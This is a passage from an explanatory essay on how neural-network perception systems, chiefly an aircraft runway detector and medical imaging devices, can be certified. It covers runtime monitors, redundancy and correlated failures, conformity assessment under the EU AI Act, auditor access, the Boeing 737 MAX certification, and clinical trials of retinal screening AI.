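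About 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured block in the top left of the image to mark which runway the network should locate. They excluded that block when they fitted and analysed the atoms. The 82% therefore gives little information about how the detector chooses between parallel runways, and a mistake in that choice would guide the aircraft to the wrong one.

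The study also uses the atoms to build a runtime monitor that is meant to complement monitors that check the camera image or the reported corners. The monitor rejects an image by default, and each active atom from a selected list can only make acceptance more likely. With a list of 34 atoms, 78% of them contentful, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96.

That result comes from an easy test. The images the monitor had to reject were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame, so it mostly had to tell whether a runway was there. The dangerous case is when the detector misplaces the corners of a runway in full view, for example because snow hides the threshold stripes. An AUROC measured on such images would be much better evidence that the monitor can catch the detector's mistakes.

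## Certifying the system around the network

If nobody can show how the network finds the runway, the developer can try to depend on it less. Other components can catch the network's errors or take over from it, and engineers can often verify those components by conventional methods. The limit of 1 dangerous error in 1,000 approaches already depends on such a component, an independent check that catches 99% of the errors. Each component reduces what the developer has to show about the network, but the developer then has to support a new safety claim about that component.

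| Component | Example for the runway detector | What the developer must now show |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | Reject images that are too dark or too low in contrast | Dangerous errors rarely occur on the images it accepts |
| Output check | Reject corners that don't fit the runway's known shape | Wrong corners rarely fit that shape |
| Second sensor | Compare the position with satellite navigation | Both positions are rarely wrong in the same way |
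| Fallback | Climb away and fly another approach | The aircraft can do this safely whenever the check rejects a result |
| Human | The pilot watches the approach and takes over | The pilot notices an error in time |

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Engineers call the basic design a Simplex architecture. As *GURU* (2026) describes it, an unverified component runs the system until it nears the limit of safe operation, when a decision module switches control to a simpler, verified component. The guarantee depends on that simpler component. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the design to obstacle detection, assumes that the safety layer never fails within its verified domain.

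Cima and colleagues discuss an aircraft that taxis along a centreline found by a neural network. A monitor stops the aircraft if GPS and inertial sensors place it too far to one side, or if a conventional vision program's output doesn't match the network's. The monitor can also stop the aircraft when another neural network classifies the camera image as unfamiliar, but the designers don't rely on that network for safety. The developer now has to show only that the aircraft will stop in time when the first network fails to find the line, instead of showing that the network always finds it.

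Cima and colleagues doubt that this works for harder tasks. Stopping is simple, but it isn't safe on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. Recognising a danger, such as a vehicle on the runway, can also be as hard as the original task. Even with a perfect monitor, we know only that the system will detect the network's failures, not that the network will do its job. They would therefore give the network, its tracking software and its check for unfamiliar images a high assurance level together, and wouldn't lower it because the system has a monitor.

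A landing aircraft has a well-practised fallback, which is to climb away. But the satellite check is missing when the aircraft depends most on the camera, because one reason to fit a camera is to land when satellite navigation is jammed or unavailable.

### Two networks that read runway signs

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider three uses for a network that detects airport signs during taxiing. If the system only reads signs aloud, they assign it Level D, because the pilot can still see the signs and controls the aircraft. If it warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and brakes when the pilot doesn't react, it is Level C. If it guides an aircraft without a pilot, it is Level A or B. The network is the same in all three, so the level depends on what else can prevent its errors from causing an accident.

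In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built the Level C version by adding a second network and a comparator. The two networks have different designs, and different people developed them in different programming languages, using images from different flight simulators. The comparator passes on the first network's answer only if the second reports the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. The researchers argue that, with this arrangement, each network needs to meet only Level D.

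They examined 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. They met 14 directly, covered four by testing the networks rather than the onboard code, and justified five by the architecture. Most of those five concern traceability and test coverage, which networks can't satisfy in the usual way. (Their detailed list justifies only four by the architecture. The fifth concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control, and they say conventional methods would work for it but were outside the study.) The developer has to show that the two networks rarely make the same mistake, instead of tracing each network's design to its requirements.

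The study doesn't show this, because it doesn't report how often both networks are wrong together. The researchers chose the comparator's threshold to keep the system's output available more than 95% of the time. At that threshold, two boxes match if their shared area is at least 0.32 of the total area they cover, so boxes of equal size can be half a width apart and still match. Half a width may be acceptable for a sign, but for a runway 45 metres wide it is about 23 metres. Both networks also use the same camera, so a dirty lens can cause errors in both.

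### When fog affects the network and its check

A network that errs in 1 approach in 1,000 meets the overall target of 1 in 100,000 only if the check misses no more than 1% of the errors that the network actually makes.

Suppose the check is a second network using the same camera, and both networks make more errors in fog. Fog is outside the runway detector's domain, but it can drift across the approach after the last weather report. The table gives illustrative figures for 100,000 approaches.

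| | Clear | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Dangerous network errors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share the check misses | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Undetected errors | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10 |

The check misses 10% of the errors that occur, so the overall rate of undetected errors is 1 in 10,000, ten times the target. An ordinary test could easily fail to reveal this, because if the developer inserted false positions into randomly chosen approaches, nearly all of those approaches would be in clear weather, and the check would appear to miss only about 1.2% of the false positions.

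The classic evidence for common failures comes from ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without consulting each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each version ran on a million random test cases in 1984. The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests.

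If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be 0° but forgot that it could be 180°. This mistake made one version fail on 231 tests and another fail on 37 of the same tests.

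Knight and Leveson caution that they tested one small program and that their result doesn't make multiple versions useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton showing that multiple versions can improve reliability even when they don't fail independently. But without independence, the versions' failure rates can't simply be multiplied to get the probability that they all fail together.

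Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why failures in two versions of a system coincide even when the developers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other version is more likely to fail too. Foggy images are an obvious example of hard inputs for vision networks.

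Developers have a strong incentive to assume that redundant channels fail independently. If two independent channels each failed in about 1 approach in 31,600, both would fail together in about 1 approach in a billion, and testing each channel would take about 95,000 approaches without a failure instead of 3 billion. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tests this assumption on neural networks for simple classification tasks and concludes that redundancy doesn't necessarily solve the testing problem.

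Using a different kind of sensor should help more than using a different network. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that even when fog affects both a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, the camera may miss a real object while the lidar may report one that isn't there. But *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object because their software has trouble separating it from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that delayed data and misaligned sensors can corrupt the combined result while each sensor appears to work correctly.

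Littlewood and Rushby do find a case in which multiplication is justified. If a check is so simple that it may contain no faults at all, then

P(system fails) ≤ P(network errs) × P(check is imperfect)

A perfect check never fails, even on hard inputs, so it cannot fail together with the network. The formula also covers the worst case, in which an imperfect check fails every time the network does. If the assessor knew that the check had a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, a network error rate of 1 in 1,000 would again give 1 in 100,000. In practice, the assessor must estimate both numbers, and doubts about one may be linked to doubts about the other.

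Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a simple hard-wired shutdown system backs up a complex one with about 100,000 lines of code. This argument is harder to make for the runway detector. "Perfect" here means the check never misses a dangerous error, which requires more than correct code. A faultless comparison program will still accept a wrong position if the satellite position is wrong in the same way, and a second vision network with a known error rate can't be called possibly perfect.

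### Rejecting corners that don't fit the runway

An output check can use geometry instead of another sensor. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. Their network reports each runway corner together with a standard deviation, its estimate of how far off the corner may be. The check then works as follows:

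1. It finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the reported corners and the runway's known dimensions.
2. It calculates where the corners should appear in the image from that position.
3. It compares these with the reported corners, dividing each difference by the network's standard deviation.
4. It adds up the squares of the results and rejects the image if the total is too large.

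If the far corners are badly misplaced, no aircraft position fits all four, and the total rises. The researchers simulated this by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres in every image, and the altered results were clearly separate from the normal ones. This shows that the check catches one kind of large error, but they don't report how many of the network's own dangerous errors it would catch.

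The geometry also limits what the check can catch. Four corners give eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and attitude account for six, which leaves only two for finding errors. Many combinations of wrong corners therefore fit a wrong position perfectly. For instance, if all four corners shift together, the change can look like a movement of the aircraft. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and can't detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. The check would also accept the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions.

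The developer has to show that dangerous errors produce a poor fit and that the network's standard deviations are realistic, but no longer that the corners are always right. On the validation images the standard deviations were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20%. If errors are 20% larger than the network predicts, a threshold meant to reject 1% of good images would reject about 4%, for a fit with two more measurements than unknowns. If the standard deviations are too large, the check accepts more bad results. They are least reliable on unfamiliar images, where the network may be confident and wrong. Engineers can verify the geometry because it is conventional code, but the check also relies on standard deviations from the network being checked.

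### Storing every wrong answer in a table

A "safety net" can remove a network's errors completely, but only for certain tasks. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) apply one to two simplified aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. A table already gives the right advice for each situation, but at more than 4 gigabytes it is too large for current aircraft computers. They train small networks to reproduce the table, run them on every entry, and store the correct advice for each entry the networks get wrong in a smaller table. In use, the system checks the smaller table first and runs a network only if the situation isn't there.

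The networks were right on 99.65% of the entries for turns and 97.77% of those for climbs and descents. The smaller tables therefore hold about 7,500 corrections out of 2.2 million entries for turns and about 810,000 out of 36 million for climbs and descents. A worse network would only make the table of corrections bigger. Including the networks, the system for turns takes up roughly 5 megabytes and the one for climbs and descents roughly 230. Christensen and colleagues use the same data for training and testing, which would normally invalidate a test but is reasonable here because the data include every case on the grid.

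Correctness now depends on the original table and the lookup program, and the network only saves memory. The guarantee covers only the grid points. The system rounds a real situation to the nearest grid point, so its advice between points may differ from that of the original system, which interpolates. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full system for unmanned aircraft would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 for each part of their turning system.

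The method can't work for the runway detector itself, because the number of possible 224×224 colour images has more than 360,000 digits and nobody has a table of the correct runway corners for them. It could suit a later component with a few numerical inputs, such as one that turns the aircraft's position and speed into a warning, provided engineers already know the right output for every combination of inputs.

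### Trained monitors and false alarms

Simple input checks are easy to verify. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring each image's brightness, contrast and variety of pixel values and comparing them with the ranges in the development data. The developer should take these measurements before any automatic correction, because brightening a dark image can bring it into range without restoring the lost detail. But a sunny image of a runway with snow covering its threshold stripes could pass all three checks.

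A trained monitor might recognise the snow. One common type, the autoencoder, compresses an image, reconstructs it and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The developer then has a second network to test, with its own training data and error rate. If both networks learned from images without snow, both may handle it badly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends simplifying trained monitors or restricting them to algorithms that engineers can verify. I think a trained monitor should also get credit only for the share of the detector's real errors it catches, with fog and snow counted separately.

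A stricter monitor catches more errors but also rejects more good results. Suppose the network makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 approaches, and the monitor catches 99% of them but wrongly rejects 1% of the good approaches. It then catches 99 errors and rejects 999 good approaches, so about 91% of its alarms are false, and the aircraft climbs away unnecessarily about once in every 100 approaches. That adds traffic and workload, and pilots may learn to distrust the alarm. Christensen and colleagues note that the collision-avoidance system now in use often gives false alerts. The developer therefore needs limits on both false alarms and missed errors, and should test both on the same approaches.

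### Whether a pilot can catch a rare error

The sign reader can be Level D because the pilot is already reading the signs and can still rely on the view from the cockpit if an announcement is wrong. A pilot who only supervises is harder to count on. If automatic checks let through 1 dangerous error in 100,000 approaches, a pilot who flies 500 approaches a year would meet one about every 200 years. At 70 metres a second, an aircraft 280 metres from the runway reaches it in four seconds. In that time, the pilot has to notice the error, decide that the system is wrong and act.

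Drivers have the same problem. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

A developer could test pilots in a simulator by inserting wrong positions, but pilots in a simulator expect faults and may react faster than they would after years of normal landings. The tests would also need to include poor visibility. In clear weather, the pilot is a good check on the runway detector because people and networks tend to make different mistakes. In fog, the pilot may see no more of the runway than the camera does, so the assessor can't multiply their average error rates to estimate how often both fail, just as it can't with two networks.

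People are a better safety barrier when they do the task and the machine checks them. In the Level C sign system, the pilot steers and the system brakes only if the pilot ignores a warning. The system's errors can still cause harm, for example if it brakes suddenly when there is no sign, but a missed sign becomes dangerous only if the pilot misses it too. The equivalent for the runway detector would be a system that warns pilots when their approach looks wrong. This is much easier to justify than a system that flies the approach while pilots watch.

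## Who assesses the system and what the assessor may examine

The developer of the runway detector holds the images, the trained network and the record of every test the network failed. The value of a certificate therefore depends on who assesses the system and how much of this material they get to see.

The table compares the three kinds of assessor in broad terms, since the details differ between industries.

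| | Developer (self-assessment) | Accredited outside body | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The developer | The developer, though the body can demand more | The developer proposes them and the authority accepts or rejects the plan |
| Who runs them | The developer | The developer, and the body too if it isn't satisfied | Mostly the developer, sometimes with officials watching |
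| Who sees the failures | The developer | The body sees those the developer reports and those in its own tests | The authority sees those the developer reports and those its officials witness |

Self-assessment is cheap, and the developer knows the system best, but the developer can also repeat a test privately and report only a run that passed. A detector that fails dangerously in 1 approach in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-approach test. If the developer runs the whole test ten times, with new approaches each time, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40%. An outside assessor can prevent such selective reporting by requiring the developer to register each test before it starts.

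### The EU AI Act's two routes

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, uses both self-assessment and assessment by outside bodies. It treats a system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law. A system also counts as high-risk if its use is on the Act's own list, which includes biometrics, education and employment.

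One route is internal control, which does not require anyone outside the company to examine the system before it goes on sale. Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the developer confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It then compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and checks that its development process matches the documentation.

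The other route, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, requires a notified body, an assessment organisation that a national authority has appointed for this work. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and its access to the AI system itself increases in steps:

1. **Data:** The body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its task. It may get this access remotely.
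2. **Tests:** It can ask the developer for more evidence or more tests. If the developer's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
3. **Model:** It can examine the trained model and the relevant parameters only if this is necessary and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and the law on trade secrets still applies.

The developer must also let the body into the premises where it designs and tests the system. After approval, the body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the developer has to retrain the system before reapplying.

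Access to the data lets a notified body look for near-copies of training images in the test set, which no test score would reveal. The rule on tests is weak because a body that is easily satisfied never has to run its own. Statistical checks such as RoMA need only the network's outputs, but, as Levy and Perl point out, the usual exact verifiers need its parameters. Because access to the model is restricted, a notified body can't repeat a developer's robustness proof unless the developer volunteers the model or the body has tried all other ways of assessing the system. Developers should get credit only for evidence the assessor can reproduce.

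### A face-recognition camera, a medical scanner, a car and an aircraft

| System | Who assesses it | Access under the AI Act | Start of the Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote face recognition | The developer or a notified body, depending on the standards applied | Annex VII, if a notified body is involved | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical imaging device | A notified body under medical device law | Annex VII's rules on data, tests and the model | 2 August 2028 |
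| Car | A national approval authority under vehicle law | None | No date yet |
| Aircraft | EASA, under aviation law | None | Depends on EASA's rules |

For remote face recognition, the European Commission's *Article 43* lets the developer choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request, and a developer who follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system under Annex VII. In that procedure only, a public authority takes the notified body's place if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. Read literally, the article therefore lets a developer who has fully applied the standards assess its own police face-recognition system. Most other uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment,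 involve no notified body.

A medical imaging device goes through the procedure in medical device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. Under the original Act, the body could see the data and run tests, but the Act didn't require it to assess how the developer would manage the AI system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that examining only the product is inconclusive when nobody can adequately predict the system's behaviour, so the assessor also needs to know how the company would deal with unexpected behaviour. They also criticise the Commission's proposed amendment because in some cases it would have allowed an assessor to examine only the organisation and never test the system.

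The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) avoids both faults by requiring an assessment of the quality management system and keeping the rules on data, tests and the model. But it leaves another gap that Jacobs and colleagues identified. Most custom-made medical devices don't need an outside assessment, even when their failure could kill a patient. An AI system in such a device therefore isn't high-risk under the Act, and neither of the Act's assessment routes applies to it.

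Cars and aircraft are in a separate part of the Act, and most of its requirements don't apply to them directly. For cars, Jacobs and colleagues found no AI Act procedure in force and no timetable for one. For aircraft, the Omnibus requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's current proposal is meant to do this. A notified body will therefore not assess the runway detector, and Annex VII gives EASA no rights to the detector's data or parameters, so any such rights have to come from aviation law. The Omnibus lets EU countries allow tests of such systems in real conditions, under a plan that the developer and the authority agree on.

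### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It became Regulation 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council attributed the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

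A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a face-recognition system before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without an AI Act assessment as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant changes, even ones that would make the system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

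On 19 October, the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had listed EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers how a company organises its work, not the separate requirements on data, accuracy and robustness, so it can't give a face-recognition developer the right to use internal control. If the standards for those requirements aren't ready by December 2027, and the Commission has issued no common specifications, every such developer will need a notified body.

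The standards affect more than the choice of route, because they may determine what counts as an adequate test. Standards organisations, rather than parliaments, write them. In November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make this work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Notified bodies also need the right expertise. The Omnibus introduces codes that specify which kinds of AI each body may assess, including one for systems that process images and video. That code covers both a face-recognition camera and an eye scanner, so a second code identifies the product or biometric use. Existing medical notified bodies can assess AI under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by early 2028.

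### Whether an audit can rely on outputs alone

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that an auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs will miss too much. An auditor who also has the network's parameters can search for failures more effectively, study its internal workings and train it further to see what changes. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results.

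The runway detector shows why searching is easier with the parameters. An assessor might want to know which small changes to a 224×224 image would move a corner the most. With outputs only, the simplest method is to alter each of the 150,528 values one at a time, rerunning the network each time. At 100 images a second, this takes about 25 minutes per image. With the parameters, the assessor can use the same kind of calculus as in training to get the answer for all the values in about the time of a few runs. Faster methods that use only outputs give approximate answers.

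Casper and colleagues draw many of their examples from language models, and their argument applies unevenly to a frozen vision system. An assessor can estimate the runway detector's failure rate from its outputs alone, given new, representative images with reliable labels. Judging a failure rate that the developer reports requires more than outputs, but the test log is more useful for this than the parameters. Annex VII is therefore right to give assessors access to data before the model, but it should make the model easier to obtain for assessors who have a specific test in mind.

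Developers have reasons to resist outside audits. At 32 bits per parameter, the Stanford detector's 21 million parameters fit in a file of about 84 megabytes, so one careless assessor could leak years of work. Someone with that file could also design a pattern that, when painted beside a runway, shifts the corners the detector reports. Medical developers must protect patients' data too. Audits also cost money and delay the product, which hurts small companies most. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards for the security concerns. These reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it, and they add to the cost.

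### Sealed test sets, supervised access and witnessed tests

An assessor can learn a good deal about a network without taking away a copy of its parameters. With a sealed test set, an outside assessor holds the test images, much as the separate certification team would in Durand and colleagues' proposal. The developer supplies the network as a locked program and learns only whether it passed, so the two sides can keep the parameters and the test images secret from each other.

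The main difficulty is collecting enough images. A sealed set of 500 images would be enough to expose a developer who claims 98% accuracy when the true figure is 90%. Rare errors are much harder to catch. A detector that fails dangerously in 1 approach in 100, ten times the limit, would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 sealed approaches without a dangerous failure. Testing for the limit would take a sealed set of 2,995 approaches. Several developers could share the cost of one collection, but a leak would then invalidate the test for all of them.

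Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, expects its members to need access to manufacturers' data and, if necessary, independent data sets for further tests (*European Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The independent data have to come from hospitals, under privacy law. If each notified body collects its own, a developer might look for the body with the easiest test.

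Supervised access suits questions that a sealed test can't answer. The assessor works at the developer's site, on the developer's computers, and leaves with the results but not the parameters. The assessor could move the runway within an image, or switch off some of the internal features that the Stanford group identified and measure how far the corners shift. The developer controls the computers, so the assessor should first check the hash of the parameter file.

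In a witnessed test, the developer runs the test while the assessor watches. This is the cheapest option and makes it harder to invent a result, especially if the assessor chooses the images on the day. But the assessor sees only that run, and can't tell without the log whether the developer has already rehearsed on similar images or rejected nine earlier networks.

### A Swiss attempt to link legal duties to tests

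Even an assessor with full access needs to know which tests would show that a system meets a legal duty such as adequate accuracy. A project by Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX tries to identify such tests. In *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues turn legal requirements into objectives. They give each objective "means of compliance", such as a document, a process or a measurement, and match these with technical methods. The first version has 44 objectives for reliability and 29 for transparency. The team found 95 methods for testing reliability and selected 50 to try out.

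The team demonstrated the scheme on a network that finds seven kinds of construction vehicle in photographs. One objective requires the developer to define performance measures and expected results. The team chose a target of more than 90% average precision, the share of reported vehicles that are correct, and acknowledged that the figure is arbitrary. They trained the network until it passed this target on the validation images.

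The seven precision figures on the test images average only 87%, so the network fell short of the target, although the paper doesn't mention this. Precision also doesn't account for vehicles that the network fails to report. The network missed 41% of mobile cranes, a figure probably based on only about 23 cranes, since the test set was 5% of the data. The results table also shows higher scores on a strict measure of box accuracy than on a looser one, which shouldn't be possible, so the two rows are probably swapped. An assessor who checked the numbers would catch all of these problems, but one who only confirmed that the developer had defined and reported its measures might not.

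The team also added simulated fog, snow, rain and dust to the images, and the network's performance fell significantly. They planned to set targets for these conditions based on the results. That is reasonable in a research project meant to demonstrate a procedure. But the scheme makes it much clearer what to measure but doesn't establish what result is good enough, so a developer who did the same could set targets that the network already met.

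*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, a companion paper by Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, applies the scheme to a network that classifies skin lesions. Privacy concerns prevent many companies from sending their data to an outside facility, so the team designed software that runs the tests on the company's own computers. One of their methods shows which patterns a network associates with a malignant lesion, but it requires access to the network's internals. Under Annex VII, a notified body that wanted to use this method without the developer's consent would first have to exhaust the alternatives.

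### When the developer pays the assessor

Under Annex VII, the developer normally chooses the notified body and pays it. A body with a reputation for demanding extra tests may lose customers to a more lenient one. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies hired in this way. The Act limits shopping around somewhat by requiring the developer to declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. National accreditation bodies also check assessors' competence and impartiality. Jacobs and colleagues consider the requirements for assessors well suited to the Act, but they work for Germany's accreditation body and so are judging a system they help to run.

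The Omnibus contains a better arrangement for a small group of high-risk systems, those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company. If one of them needs an outside assessment, as a face-recognition system might, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts it to a notified body. The developer still pays the fee, but the body acts for the Commission, which can take the work away if the body does it badly. The body therefore has less to gain from being lenient. Extending this arrangement to medical devices would remove much of the conflict of interest, though the Commission would need enough staff to judge the assessors' work.

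Public authorities have a related problem when they delegate checks to the developer's own employees. The FAA delegates because it has too few engineers to check every detail of an airliner. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives acted for the FAA during certification of the 737 MAX while Boeing paid their salaries.

The US House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software later involved in both crashes activated by mistake. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and the pilot called the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the result. At least one authorised representative also knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft with a warning that didn't work, but didn't tell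 the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived potential "undue pressure".

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that penalises supervisors who interfere with these employees. The law helps employees who want to speak up, but the FAA still depends on someone deciding to do so. If Boeing had been required to give the FAA every relevant test result, including the bad ones, the FAA would have learned of the ten-second response without anyone risking their job.

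## What approved systems were tested on, and how long an approval holds

A developer finds it harder to hide a bad result when outsiders grade the answers and the pass marks are fixed before the test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had evidence from such a test when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and was the first device the FDA allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

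### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US sites. The developer froze the software before the trial. The staff who took the photographs had never used a retinal camera and received four hours of training. Professional photographers also took wider images and cross-sectional scans of the same eyes, which a reading centre in Wisconsin graded to establish the right answers. The trial therefore tested the whole procedure, including the camera and the people using it, whereas a held-out test set covers only the network.

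The targets were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system refers, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system clears. IDx-DR referred 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjusting for extra high-risk patients recruited during the trial, the researchers reported 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

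Both figures beat their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial is good evidence that IDx-DR finds at least about 82% of cases, but weaker evidence that it finds at least 85%. The system also gave no result for about 4% of the patients whose images the reading centre could grade.

Missing one case in eight can be reasonable for screening, because the disease usually develops slowly, the patient should be tested again in a year, and many people with diabetes otherwise get no eye examination. The same miss rate would be unacceptable for a runway detector.

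The figures also depend on how doctors define the disease. Van der Heijden, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the European version on patients in routine Dutch diabetes care, in *Validation of automated screening for referable diabetic retinopathy with the IDx-DR device in the Hoorn Diabetes Care System*. For the same photographs and software output, sensitivity was 91% against one grading scale and 68% against another. The 91% is imprecise because only 22 patients had the disease on that scale, but an assessor still needs to know which scale was used to tell what the system detects.

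Later use has shown more about access than about accuracy. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the automated test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist as usual. Testing the network alone could not have shown this large benefit. But the participants were aged 8 to 21, and the FDA had authorised the device, IDx-DR, for adults aged 22 and over, so the trial doesn't show how accurate it is for those patients.

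### The evidence behind most imaging clearances

IDx-DR needed a trial partly because nothing like it was on the market. Most imaging systems take an easier route called 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. The FDA can accept tests on stored images for 510(k) clearance.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices, about three quarters of them in radiology. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that no such study had been done for 24%. Of the 505, 41 had a prospective study, which recruits patients after the plan is fixed, and 12 had a randomised trial. Fewer than a third gave results separately for men and women.

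A public summary can leave out evidence that the FDA saw, so these figures may make the reviews look weaker than they were. But a hospital choosing a device has only the summary, so it can't check whether the test patients resembled its own.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation. A short trial in real clinics might have revealed the errors that users found within months. But this doesn't prove that a trial would have prevented the recalls, because some faults are in ordinary software, and people have more chances to notice faults in widely used devices.

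### Google's retinal system in Thai clinics

In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a Google system for the same eye disease on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national programme. The system had a sensitivity of 97%, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders, and a specificity of 96%, compared with the graders' 98%. The photographs came from the right country and patients, but the researchers had kept only those clear enough to grade, so the test didn't show how the system handles unclear ones.

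Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. In the others, patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim. Nurses sometimes thought they could read images the system had rejected.

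Refusing a poor image is cautious, but in this study it burdened some patients. The study's rules required a specialist referral for every patient with an ungradable image, which for some meant a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for this reason. Slow internet connections also delayed results. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200.

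The study by Beede and colleagues shows that the 97% applied to fewer patients than a reader might assume. It doesn't show that the figure was wrong, because it examined how people worked with the system and did not measure accuracy. If the system gives an answer for 79% of patients and finds 97% of the cases among them, it finds about 77% of all cases, assuming the disease is equally common among the rejected patients. Finding the cases among the rejected patients depends on those patients making the journey.

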